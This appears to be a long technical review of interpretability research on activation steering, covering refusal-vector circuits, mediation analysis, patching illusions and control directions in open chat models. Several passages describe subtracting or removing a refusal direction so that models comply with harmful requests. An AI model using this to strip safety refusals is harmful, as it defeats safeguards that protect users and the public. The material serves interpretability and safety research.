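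In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced these routes for refusal in chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They built a difference-in-means vector from harmful requests, which the models normally refuse, and harmless ones, which they answer. Adding the vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. They scored components in the steered model to find out how steering works, whereas GCM scores heads in the unsteered model to decide where to steer.

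### Patching a whole steered answer

The mediators in this study are connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later component. For example, a connection might run from an MLP in layer 16 to one head in layer 18. As in path patching, when an intervention changes the value on that connection, only that head receives the changed value. The study includes only connections after the steering layer, which number 8,790 in Gemma, 124,441 in Llama and 195,865 in Qwen.

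Steered and unsteered answers soon use different words, and after that a difference in activations would reflect the words as well as the vector. Cheng and colleagues therefore fix the text. They generate the steered answer once, feed it to the model with and without the vector, and compare the most probable next token at every position. With $y$ for the steered run's top token and $y^*$ for the unsteered run's, the measure is

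$$m = f_y - f_{y^*}$$

Suppose steering makes a model answer a question about baking bread with "I cannot help with that". Right after the prompt, the steered run favours "I" and the unsteered run favours "To", so the researchers include this position. After "I cannot", both runs may favour "help" because the preceding words already make the refusal clear. The measure is then zero by definition, so the researchers skip that position.

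A connection's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when its value in the unsteered run is replaced with its value from the steered run. The researchers estimate this effect with integrated gradients, averaging slopes at ten steering strengths between zero and full. They then average the estimates over positions and answers. They also repeat the procedure with the unsteered answer as the fixed text and the roles of the two runs swapped.

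The analysis included only prompts on which steering worked (79% to 100% of them), so the scores describe successful steering and can't explain the failures. Refusals tend to be short. In Llama they made up only about a tenth of the response tokens, so an average over positions mostly reflects compliant text. This imbalance probably matters little, because circuits built from refusals alone or from compliant answers alone mostly worked too.

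### A tenth of the connections

To build a circuit of $n$ connections, Cheng and colleagues take those with the highest scores, discard any that don't lie on a path from the steering layer to the output, and fill the gaps with the next best. They then steer the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that remains:

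$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the measure in the fully steered model, $m(\varnothing)$ in the unsteered model, and $m(C)$ in the model with only the circuit steered. If these are 5, −3 and 4, faithfulness is 7/8.

| Model | Connections after the steering layer | Needed for a faithfulness of 0.85 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
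| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Faithfulness was close to zero when only the connections outside the circuit were steered. This matters because a high score for the circuit alone would not rule out a second, independent route through the rest of the model. In tests on Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice the size had a faithfulness below 0.1.

Faithfulness measures only whether the circuit favours the right next token in an answer that the fully steered model has already written. The test also used the same prompts that were used to compute the scores. The result is good evidence that about a tenth of the connections carry most of the effect on these prompts, but it doesn't show that the circuit could generate a whole refusal by itself.

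### Which tokens a head reads and what it copies

An attention head does two separate jobs. Its queries and keys (the QK circuit) determine how much weight it gives to each token, and its values and output matrix (the OV circuit) determine what it copies from those tokens. With $A_{ij}$ for the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $x_j$ for the normalised residual stream at $j$, the head's output is

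$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

An attention head at the question mark in "Talk in verse. What is time?" might put a weight of 0.8 on "verse". The head's QK circuit sets that weight, and its OV circuit determines what information about "verse" the head copies to the question mark. A steering vector could work by changing which words heads attend to or what they copy.

The strongest connections suggest that the vector's effect travels by copying, since few of them lead to queries or keys. Of the top 100 in Gemma, 50 lead to MLPs, 34 straight to the output matrix, 16 to attention values, and none to queries or keys. Queries and keys receive 7.5% of the top 1,000 in Llama and 5.8% of the top 1,500 in Qwen. But they receive over 40% of all connections in these two models' full circuits, and many weak connections could add up to a large effect.

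Cheng and colleagues tested this by freezing the attention weights. For each new token, they ran the model without steering on the text so far and stored every attention weight. They then ran it with steering, using the stored weights, and picked the next token. They froze the values in a similar way. In two further tests, they removed only the steering vector itself from the inputs to the values or to the MLPs, leaving whatever earlier steered components had added. The table shows how far steering success fell, in percentage points averaged over the three models.

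| Intervention | Refusing harmless requests | Complying with harmful ones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen (QK) | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Values frozen (OV) | 67 | 61 | 64 |
| Vector removed from value inputs | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Vector removed from MLP inputs | 46 | 44 | 45 |

Freezing QK caused an average drop of 8.83 points, compared with 64 for OV. These drops overlap because heads and MLPs feed into one another, so they can't be read as shares of the total effect. They also vary by model. Freezing QK caused drops of 3 and 6 points in Gemma but 11 and 15 in Llama, where attention weights clearly play some part.

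The frozen attention weights come from an unsteered run on text that includes the steered answer so far. If that answer already begins "I cannot", heads can still attend to those words. The test therefore excludes the vector's direct effect on attention, but not its indirect effect through the words already generated.

### Steering value vectors

A short derivation shows why attention weights matter so little here. Steering adds the same vector $s$, scaled by the steering strength, to the residual stream at every token. Before a head reads the stream, the normalisation step divides it by a measure of its size and multiplies each entry by a learned number. The OV matrix is linear, so the head's output splits into a part from the original stream and a part from $s$.

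The part from $s$ points in the same direction at every token. A weighted average of vectors that all point one way also points that way, however the head distributes its weights. If the contribution is (2, 1) at each of three tokens, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give (2, 1), and so do three equal weights. Each head $h$ therefore adds a fixed direction to the stream, which Cheng and colleagues call its steering value vector:

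$$\mathrm{svv}^h(s) = (s \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV}^h$$

The vector $\gamma$ contains the learned parameters of the normalisation step. The prompt affects only the length of the contribution. In the third test in the table, removing this term from all heads causes a drop of 47 points, which is 73% of the drop from freezing the values altogether. The rest of the drop comes from changes that earlier steered components made to the stream.

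The argument depends on adding the vector at every token. Turner and colleagues' activation addition adds it only at the start of the prompt, so a head at a later token passes the vector on only to the extent that it attends to those first positions. QK should matter more in that case, but the refusal experiments don't test this prediction.

Steering value vectors can also be easier to interpret than the vector they come from. The logit lens multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens it favours. For one trained refusal vector in Gemma, the top tokens were unrelated fragments such as "httphttps" and "disambiguazione". After multiplication by the OV matrix of one layer-16 head, they included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The results for other heads were less clear. Cheng and colleagues display tokens they selected by hand from each head's top 20, and their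 full list for one layer-17 head contains "never" and "malignant" among many fragments of foreign words. The output of one head pushed against the refusal-related concepts, so part of the vector's effect counteracts the rest.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues also trained two refusal vectors each for Gemma and Llama, one with a language-modelling loss and one with a preference loss. The vectors from the three methods had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits were very similar. A larger circuit from one method usually contained about 90% or more of a smaller circuit from another, even though the largest circuit covered less than 15% of all connections.

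Circuits can share connections and still function differently, so the researchers swapped circuits between steering methods. When they steered with one method's vector and allowed only another method's circuit to respond, most of the effect remained for every combination. Vectors that point in different directions, like those from Stoehr and colleagues' repeated fits, can therefore work by the same mechanism, because later layers can turn dissimilar vectors into similar effects.

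The three methods were not fully independent, though. All three vectors were added at the same layer. The training data for the two learned vectors also included compliant answers to harmful requests, which came from a model steered with the difference-in-means vector. Some of the agreement could therefore come from shared data.

A small fraction of each vector's entries produces most of its steering effect. Cheng and colleagues scored each entry by estimating how strongly the output responds to a change in it, then set the low-scoring entries to zero. Steering kept most of its effect with about 85% of entries at zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama, where 117 of 3,072 entries remained. Much simpler rules worked nearly as well. Steering still worked after removing a random 40% of entries or the smallest 80%, so the causal scores helped mainly when removing more than that. The remaining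 entries in the three vectors overlapped more than chance would predict.

In the most extreme case, with only nine entries left, the difference-in-means vector in Llama could still make the model comply with harmful requests but could rarely make it refuse harmless ones. The model complied with 83% of harmful requests in one test set, compared with 87% for the full vector. When the team added the vector to induce refusal, the model still answered 95.5% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the full vector.

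Setting most of a steering vector's entries to zero can disturb the model more than adding the full vector. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, was 12.8 for unsteered Gemma on a general collection of text, 17.6 with the full vector, and 20.1 with 84% of the vector's entries set to zero.

These findings cover one concept, refusal, steered at one layer per model in models of at most 8 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues chose refusal partly because it is easy to steer, and they acknowledge that some findings may be specific to it. They also leave the MLPs largely unexplained, although about half of the strongest connections lead to them.

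### Vectors trained for reasoning

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) added one vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. They froze all other weights and trained the vector by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. Qwen's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 14% before training, 40% with a single vector at the best layer, and 44% after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

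Vectors added at many different layers worked about equally well. To test whether an early vector acts at later layers as a vector trained there would, the team compared the shift it causes at those layers with the vectors trained for them. In Qwen, the shift from a vector added at layer 10 had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the vector trained for layer 11, but only 0.09 with the one for layer 19. The shift at layer 19 still includes the added vector, but it also includes the changes that vector caused in the outputs of the layers in between. For example, if the added vector is (4, 0) and those changes add (1, 3), the total shift is (5, 3), which points 31 degrees away from the added vector.

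The shifts became more alike again near the output. At the end of the model, the average shifts from vectors at all layers except the last had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75. As with refusal, vectors that differ at the point where they are added can have similar effects on the output.

The last layer's vector works differently from the others and has a similarity of only about 0.21 to them. No layer comes after it, so it can only raise the logits of certain tokens directly. In Qwen it mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt for the untrained model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Most of this vector's apparent improvement in reasoning therefore came from a better first word. In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

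A vector added just before the last layer passes through only that layer, so its route is easy to test. Adding it after the layer's attention step, so that only the MLP and the output matrix received it, kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. In Qwen, the rest came through the values of one attention head. In Llama, no single head explained the remaining gap, and several may contribute together. Attention weights do not change a constant vector as it passes through a head, so adding a suitable vector just before the MLP should have the same effect. A vector trained for that position did match the original in both models.

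Attention weights play a minor role in both these findings and the refusal results. The results differ on copying, since steering refusal depends heavily on the OV circuit, while the reasoning vector can largely bypass attention. The depth at which the vector is added is a likely reason, because a vector added in the middle of a model still has many layers of heads to pass through. But the behaviours, models and training methods also differ, so the comparison can't establish that depth is responsible.

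### Estimating the route by regression

Researchers can also do mediation analysis without patching, by recording a mediator and relating it to the outcome statistically. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used this approach to study when a model declines to answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B 500 factual questions, each with four possible answers and an option to abstain. The steering vector was the average activation on 25 questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, minus the average on 25 where the preference was weak.

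Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence and fell to 7% with the strongest steering toward high confidence. The researchers then asked whether steering changes the model's confidence or the rule it uses to turn confidence into a decision.

They treated signed steering strength $X$ as the cause and defined two parallel mediators. $M_1$ is the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining, compared with the same question without steering. $M_2$ is the change in the predicted chance of abstaining at a given level of confidence, which they took from curves fitted to steered and unsteered trials. They fitted three regressions:

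$$M_1 = a_1 X + \varepsilon_1 \qquad M_2 = a_2 X + \varepsilon_2$$

$$\log\frac{P(\text{abstain})}{1 - P(\text{abstain})} = c'X + b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2$$

The indirect effect through confidence, $a_1 b_1$, was estimated at −0.55, and the indirect effect through the decision rule, $a_2 b_2$, at −0.22. The direct effect, $c'$, was estimated at −0.32. A separate regression on steering strength alone gave a total effect of −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues report that confidence accounts for 67% of the total effect and the decision rule for 26%.

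These percentages aren't shares of a whole. The direct effect would be another 39%, and the three estimates add up to −1.09. The effects don't have to sum to the total, because coefficients in a regression on log-odds change scale when the researcher adds variables. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this but still consider the relative sizes meaningful.

The regression also requires assumptions that patching doesn't. The researchers set the steering strength, so the swing from 66.5% to 7% is an experimental result, but they only measured the mediators. They compared trials on which confidence changed a lot with trials on which it changed less, and that comparison gives the effect of confidence only if nothing else influenced both confidence and abstention. Suppose the vector also activates a head that promotes option 5, and does so most on the questions where it lowers confidence most. The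 regression would then attribute some of that head's effect to confidence. Comparing each question with its own baseline removes fixed differences between questions, but not differences in how the vector affects the model on each question.

The analysis also depends on the equations' assumptions that the relations are linear, that steering doesn't interact with the mediators, and that neither mediator affects the other. Kumaran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the mediators (−0.24), which makes a strong influence of one on the other less likely but doesn't rule it out.

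Patching needs neither kind of assumption, because the researcher sets the mediator directly and runs the model to see the outcome. But it requires a mediator inside the model, and $M_1$ is not one, because Kumaran and colleagues compute it from the same five output probabilities that decide the answer. Gemma picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than the best answer. If the best answer starts at 0.37 and abstaining at 0.25, a shift of −0.20 in $M_1$ turns the best answer's lead of 0.12 into a deficit of 0.08, so the model abstains. A strong link between $M_1$ and abstention therefore follows largely from arithmetic. $M_2$ has a similar problem, because its curves are fitted to the same abstentions that the regression is then used to explain.

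The vector may mix confidence with the decision whether to abstain. The two groups of questions used to build it differed both in how probable an answer was and in how probable abstaining was, which averaged 12% in the high-confidence group and 27% in the other. The vector could therefore contain a direct push toward or away from option 5. Rebuilding it from the earlier version of the task, in which the model could not abstain, would remove the difference in abstention.

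## What a successful intervention does and does not show about the model

Researchers often describe a vector that turns prose into verse as the model's representation of verse. That description combines three claims. The first is that a probe can tell whether the prompt calls for verse from the activation's position along the vector's direction. The second is that pushing the activation along that direction changes the style of the answer. The third is that when the model answers in verse without steering, variation in its own activations along that direction causes it to do so.

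A small example separates the claims. Suppose the relevant part of an activation has three numbers, $(a, b, c)$, and the later layers compute the log-odds of verse as

$$Y = -2 + 4b + 4c$$

The activation $(a, b, c)$ is (0, 0, 0) on the prose prompt and (2, 0, 1) on the verse prompt, so the log-odds of verse are −2 and 2. A probe can read the style perfectly from $a$, but changing $a$ has no effect because the later layers don't use it. Raising $b$ to 1 turns the prose answer into verse, but $b$ is 0 on both prompts, so it can't be why the answers differ. A probe can also read the style from $c$, and $c$ is the only component that both differs between the prompts and affects the answer, so it accounts for the difference in log-odds.

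Many attention heads in COMPASS signal correctness without affecting the answer, so they resemble $a$. Steering directions that resemble $b$ are harder to recognise, because the steered text looks the same whether a vector changes $b$ or $c$.

### Adding and removing a direction

Adding a direction tests whether a push along it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the direction is necessary for that behaviour. Arditi and colleagues made the best-known claim based on both tests in 2024, when they argued that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

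Later work found several directions that control refusal. This is consistent with the original experiments, because a direction can pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency without being the only one that does. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are $-6 + 4p + 4q$, and a harmful request sets both $p$ and $q$ to 1, so the log-odds are 2. Removing either signal lowers them to −2, so each is necessary. On a harmless request, where both signals are 0, raising either one to 2 brings the log-odds to 2, so each is also sufficient. A researcher who found only $p$ could report that one direction controls refusal, and every measurement would support the claim. Raising $p$ to 2 also makes it twice as large as it ever gets without intervention in this example.

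A component can also be sufficient to change a behavior without being necessary for it. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) studied which language a model answers in, using the principal component at each layer of Qwen 3.5 2B that best separated Chinese from English sentences. Without intervention, 89% of the characters in answers to Chinese prompts were Chinese. Pushing toward English along this component at layer 18 of 24 reduced the share to 0.3%. Removing the component in the early and middle layers, by setting it to its average value, left the share at 89%. Only removal at the last layer had a large effect, reducing the share to 18%.

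The model may not use this direction until the end, or later layers may compensate, as the backup heads do in the names task. The Chinese prompt is still there at the earlier tokens, so attention heads can copy the information back after a researcher removes it from one layer. Measuring the language component a few layers after the removal would help distinguish these explanations. No later layers can compensate for a removal at the last layer, but that layer is also easily disrupted, and strong steering there produced repetitive text.

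A removal test has to measure the model's behaviour. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering along the direction changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary because the probes fell to chance after the signal was erased. But this result only shows that the erasure worked. Erasing $a$ in the example above would make a probe trained on $a$ fail without changing any of the answers.

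### Exchanging natural values between matched prompts

A third test, unlike the first two, uses values that the model itself produces. It takes two matched prompts and swaps their coordinates along the direction, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) applies this test to prompts that contradict what the model has learned. One version of a prompt contains the sentence "The grass is definitely purple", and the other contains "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Both end with a question about the colour of the grass, and the researchers recorded whether the model's answer followed the prompt (purple) or its memory (green).

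They built a difference-in-means vector from prompts with high and low stated authority. In these prompts the context agreed with the model's memory, so the two groups didn't differ in the answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding four times the vector to low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the context from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting three times the vector from high-authority prompts lowered the share from 0.90 to 0.06.

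For the exchange, the researchers gave each low-authority run the coordinate from its high-authority counterpart, and the reverse. They did this at eight layers in the same run, always with values from unedited runs. Write $p_H$ and $p_L$ for the original rates of following the context, and $p_{H \leftarrow L}$ and $p_{L \leftarrow H}$ for the rates after the exchange. Their measure is

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

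If the exchange moved the low rate from 0.14 to 0.40 and the high rate from 0.90 to 0.64, the gap closure would be (0.26 + 0.26) / 0.76 = 0.68. A perfect mediator would move each rate to the other's original value, giving a gap closure of 2. The mediation index is half the gap closure, so it equals 1 for a perfect mediator. In Pearl's terms, the index is the average of an insertion effect and a removal effect, each as a share of the total effect.

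Gap closure was 0.68 in Qwen, 0.56 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.30 in OLMo 2 7B. Shih and colleagues describe this as reproducing 30–68% of the shift that authority causes, but their measure adds the effects of two exchanges and divides by one gap. A single exchange reproduced about 15–34% of the shift on average. This is still good evidence that the model uses the direction, since exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect. The effect is much smaller than the steering results would lead one to expect, because steering used three or four times the average natural difference.

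In Qwen, the mediation index was 0.35, about seven times that of the strongest control. The comparison with controls was less reassuring outside Qwen. One type of control used random directions that follow the main patterns of variation in the activations. In Llama, the index was only 1.2 times that of the strongest control of this type, and in OLMo the difference from these controls was marginal.

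Exchanging more coordinates raised the index but made the result harder to interpret. On 24 new subjects in Qwen, the index was 0.33 with one direction, 0.69 with two and 0.84 with four. But when the researchers rebuilt the directions after shuffling the authority labels, all 99 shuffled pairs of directions did at least as well as the real pair. The additional directions came from prompts where context and memory conflict, so they may carry the answer the model is about to give, regardless of what caused that answer.

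The direction also transferred poorly to other questions. On questions about what objects are made of, directions from the colour questions gave a gap closure of 0.09, compared with 0.57 for directions from the new task. Values transferred better than directions. Colour-task values inserted along the new task's directions gave a gap closure of 0.68.

A direction learned from questions about states separated high from low authority almost perfectly on questions about countries, and vice versa (0.995 or better on the probes' scale), but exchanging values along it at any single layer had an effect of at most 0.038. The direction seems to contain information about authority that the model doesn't use. But the comparison with the colour task isn't quite fair, because that experiment exchanged values at eight layers, and exchanging them at a single layer had a smaller effect there too.

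### The subspace illusion

Exchanging natural values between runs can also mislead. In the three-number example, take the direction halfway between $a$ and $b$, $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The coordinate along $u$ is 0 on the prose prompt and $\sqrt{2}$ on the verse prompt, so patching the verse value into the prose run adds $\sqrt{2}\,u$ and gives (1, 1, 0). The log-odds become −2 + 4 = 2, the same as on the verse prompt. Yet the model uses neither $a$ nor $b$ to choose the style. The patch reads the style from $a$, which no later layer uses, and writes it partly into $b$, which is normally inactive. The direction also passes the other tests. A probe can use its coordinate, which differs between the prompts. Adding the direction produces verse, and removing it from the verse run leaves (1, −1, 1), with log-odds of −2, so the verse disappears.

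*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an interpretability illusion in which intervening on a direction changes the output through a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use. The direction combines a part that is disconnected from the output with a part that can affect it through this pathway. The published version reports such cases in the task with Mary and John and in factual recall, and argues that they should be common. It also offers an explanation for the mismatch Hase and colleagues found between locating facts and editing them. A small edit to the weights can change a fact by activating a dormant pathway, even at a place the model doesn't normally use to recall it.

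One check is to patch the whole component. In the example, copying both $a$ and $b$ from the verse run gives (2, 0, 0), and the log-odds stay at −2. If patching one direction works but patching the whole component that contains it fails, the result is suspicious. This happened in the names task, where patching one direction within an MLP layer changed the predicted names considerably but patching the whole layer did not.

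Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject this characterisation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the technical definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed check can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the cases found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

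The definition's breadth matters because disconnected parts are common. An MLP in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768 for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on what it adds. Nearly any direction a researcher finds there will lie partly in those dimensions, even if the model really uses it. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss a direction just because it has a disconnected part. But the example above shows that inferring the model's normal mechanism from a successful patch can still fail. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, but they ask for additional evidence that the direction is faithful to the model.

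### Activations the model never produces

The patched activation (1, 1, 0) occurs on neither prompt. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that interventions often create such activations. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common methods, including patching with a mean difference, moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution.

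This can be harmless, for example if the unusual part has no effect on later layers. It is a problem when it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that takes four input values and has three units. It classifies an input as A if any unit is active. The A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates the first unit, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates the second. The B inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none. No natural input activates the third unit.

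The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the circuit classifies as A only because the third unit is active. Adding it to the second B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which the circuit classifies as A through the first unit, as it can with a natural A input. One vector can therefore use a normal route on one prompt and an artificial one on another, yet produce the same classification. The example also shows that an average may not behave like the inputs it summarizes, since the average of the two A inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates no unit and the circuit doesn't classify it as A.

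A silent unit can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. When that signal is 0.8, none of the natural inputs leads to C, but the first B input does when the vector is added. At 0.7 the same intervention looks harmless, so testing a vector in only a few contexts can miss the problem.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how unnatural a working steering vector can be. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, then used function vectors to restore the task, which was changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. The table shows each intervention's effect as a share of the gain from replacing the final token's activations at every remaining layer with those from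 the intact prompt. Because that replacement includes the last layer, it produces the same output as the intact prompt.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the intact prompt | 1% | −2% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at the length of the natural change | 1% | 2% |

Switching from the shuffled to the intact prompt changed the activation by a median length of 2.7 in Qwen and 0.8 in Llama. The function vectors were 77 times as long as that in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so steering at these layers doesn't work by recreating the activation the model has when it performs the task normally.

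However, the first row doesn't show that the natural activation is irrelevant. The earlier tokens still contain the shuffled examples, and later attention heads can still attend to them after a single patch at the final token. The experiment also covers only one layer and one task per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

The same study includes an edit that the model does use in its computation. The researchers trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed one bit of the state inside the model's activation, without changing the written text. If the model uses that bit, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the changed state. That happened in 80% of cases under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits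 of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the next state changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the edited state than a changed answer alone would be, because a vector that only favours one answer would not produce states that fit the rules of the task.

### Different vectors with the same effect

If many vectors change the behaviour equally well, success doesn't single out one of them as the model's representation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical reason to expect this. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately

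$$\Delta f \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the slope of every logit with respect to every number in the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some direction $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. In the three-number example, (0, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0) both raise the log-odds by 4, although they are 79 degrees apart.

The argument is sound whenever such directions exist, but the experiments give it less support than the paper claims. For five traits in two models, adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector made little difference to how strongly classifiers detected the trait, but it changed the logits a lot. In Qwen2.5 3B, the formality vector moved the logits 43.7 from their unsteered values, and adding a perpendicular direction of the same length moved them another 40.9. For truthfulness, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2. A direction with $J v_0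 = 0$ would have left the logits almost unchanged, so the original and perturbed steering vectors aren't equivalent, even though a classifier that checks only one trait scores them similarly.

The paper's estimate of how many ineffective directions exist has a similar problem. The paper counts the directions in which activations vary over 200 prompts, finds about 60 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and treats the rest as having no effect. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 200 directions, so at least 95% of directions would show no variation in any model of this width. A direction without natural variation can also have a strong effect, as $b$ does. The paper acknowledges that it didn't verify that the directions without variation are the ones $J$ ignores.

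In another comparison, difference-in-means and PCA vectors for sentiment in Llama had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar classifier scores. Vectors that point in nearly opposite directions should have roughly opposite effects, if they have much effect at all. The reported number compares the two steered versions with each other, so it doesn't rule out that neither vector changed sentiment much. The refusal vectors with interchangeable circuits are better evidence that different vectors can work equally well, because the researchers measured the effect of each one.

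### What control directions rule out

Researchers usually show that a vector's effect is specific by comparing it with the effects of other directions. Each kind of control rules out a different explanation.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size has the effect | A random direction may disturb the model less than the steering vector does |
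| Vector from the same examples with shuffled labels | The examples or the extraction method produce the effect without the contrast | Shuffled vectors may still point the same way as the original |
| Direction with an equal effect on unrelated prompts | General disruption of the output | Other directions may have the same specific effect |

Random directions are the easiest control to beat. In the language experiment, steering English prompts toward Chinese at layer 18 made 99% of the output Chinese, while random directions of equal length reached 3%. Related directions can be a harder test. In the function-vector study, Shih and colleagues found that the vector for the right task reached 82% in Llama, while four other directions of the same length reached at most 9%. In Qwen, a random control alone would have made the vector look specific to its task, because the vector reached 54% and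 a random direction 18%. But three directions from related sources, including another task's function vector, reached between 61% and 67%.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match directions by how much they change the model's output on unrelated prompts. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

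$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The average covers neutral prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. The strength of every direction is adjusted until $\kappa$ is between 0.09 and 0.11, without reference to the behaviour itself. Directions of equal length can have very different values of $\kappa$, so matching $\kappa$ gives a fairer comparison of dose than matching length. Raj used all three controls in the table and found an average gain of 0.124 for the steering vectors and close to zero for the controls.

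In the main SteerCheck experiment, Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3 14B at layer 28 with a vector meant to make it less sycophantic. The vector raised the model's preference for the intended answer by 4.23 logits on average. They compared the vector with 320 random directions, 320 directions within the eight main components of the activations, and 320 vectors built from the same pairs as the steering vector but with randomly reversed signs, equivalent to shuffling the labels within each pair.

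| Control directions | Effect exceeded by only 5% of them | Number above the real vector | Share with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Within main components | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Signs reversed at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The real vector passed the first two comparisons and failed the last, by a criterion the researchers had set in advance. The last column shows why. Suppose four pairs have differences (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1), which average to (4, 0). Reversing the sign of the last pair gives an average of (2, 0.5). This vector is about half as long, but rescaling removes that difference, and its cosine similarity with the original is 0.97. The more closely the pairs agree with one another, the more the shuffled vectors resemble the real one or its exact opposite, so good contrast pairs make it harder for the real vector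 to outperform this control.

Luo and colleagues estimate the size of this problem with a simple ratio. With $d_i$ for the difference in pair $i$, $u$ for the direction of the steering vector, and rms for the root mean square over pairs, it is

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

$A$ approximates the spread of the shuffled vectors' cosine similarities. In the main experiment, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the derivation, so collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the spread. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the spread was never below 0.44. All four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that the vector is unspecific. Luo and colleagues keep the negative result and recommend reporting $A$ next to it.

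The 960 control directions also show how the effect depends on the angle to the real vector. Random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to it, had 26% of its effect on average. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, more than 70 degrees away, had 73%, and directions at about 0.5 had 85%. Subtracting the real vector had almost the opposite effect (−3.90). So the direction matters, but a wide range of directions works nearly as well as the real vector, and about a quarter of the effect doesn't depend on choosing a particular direction. These percentages pool three kinds of controls and come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

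The complete test also required that the weakest individual results, near the bottom 5%, beat the controls. The sycophancy vector failed this part against all three kinds of control. A vector for continuing English text in French passed the test in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek V2 Lite, and a vector for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek only. But all three successes depend on the assumption that the signs within pairs are equally likely to be positive or negative, and none held when the analysis allowed for small departures from it.

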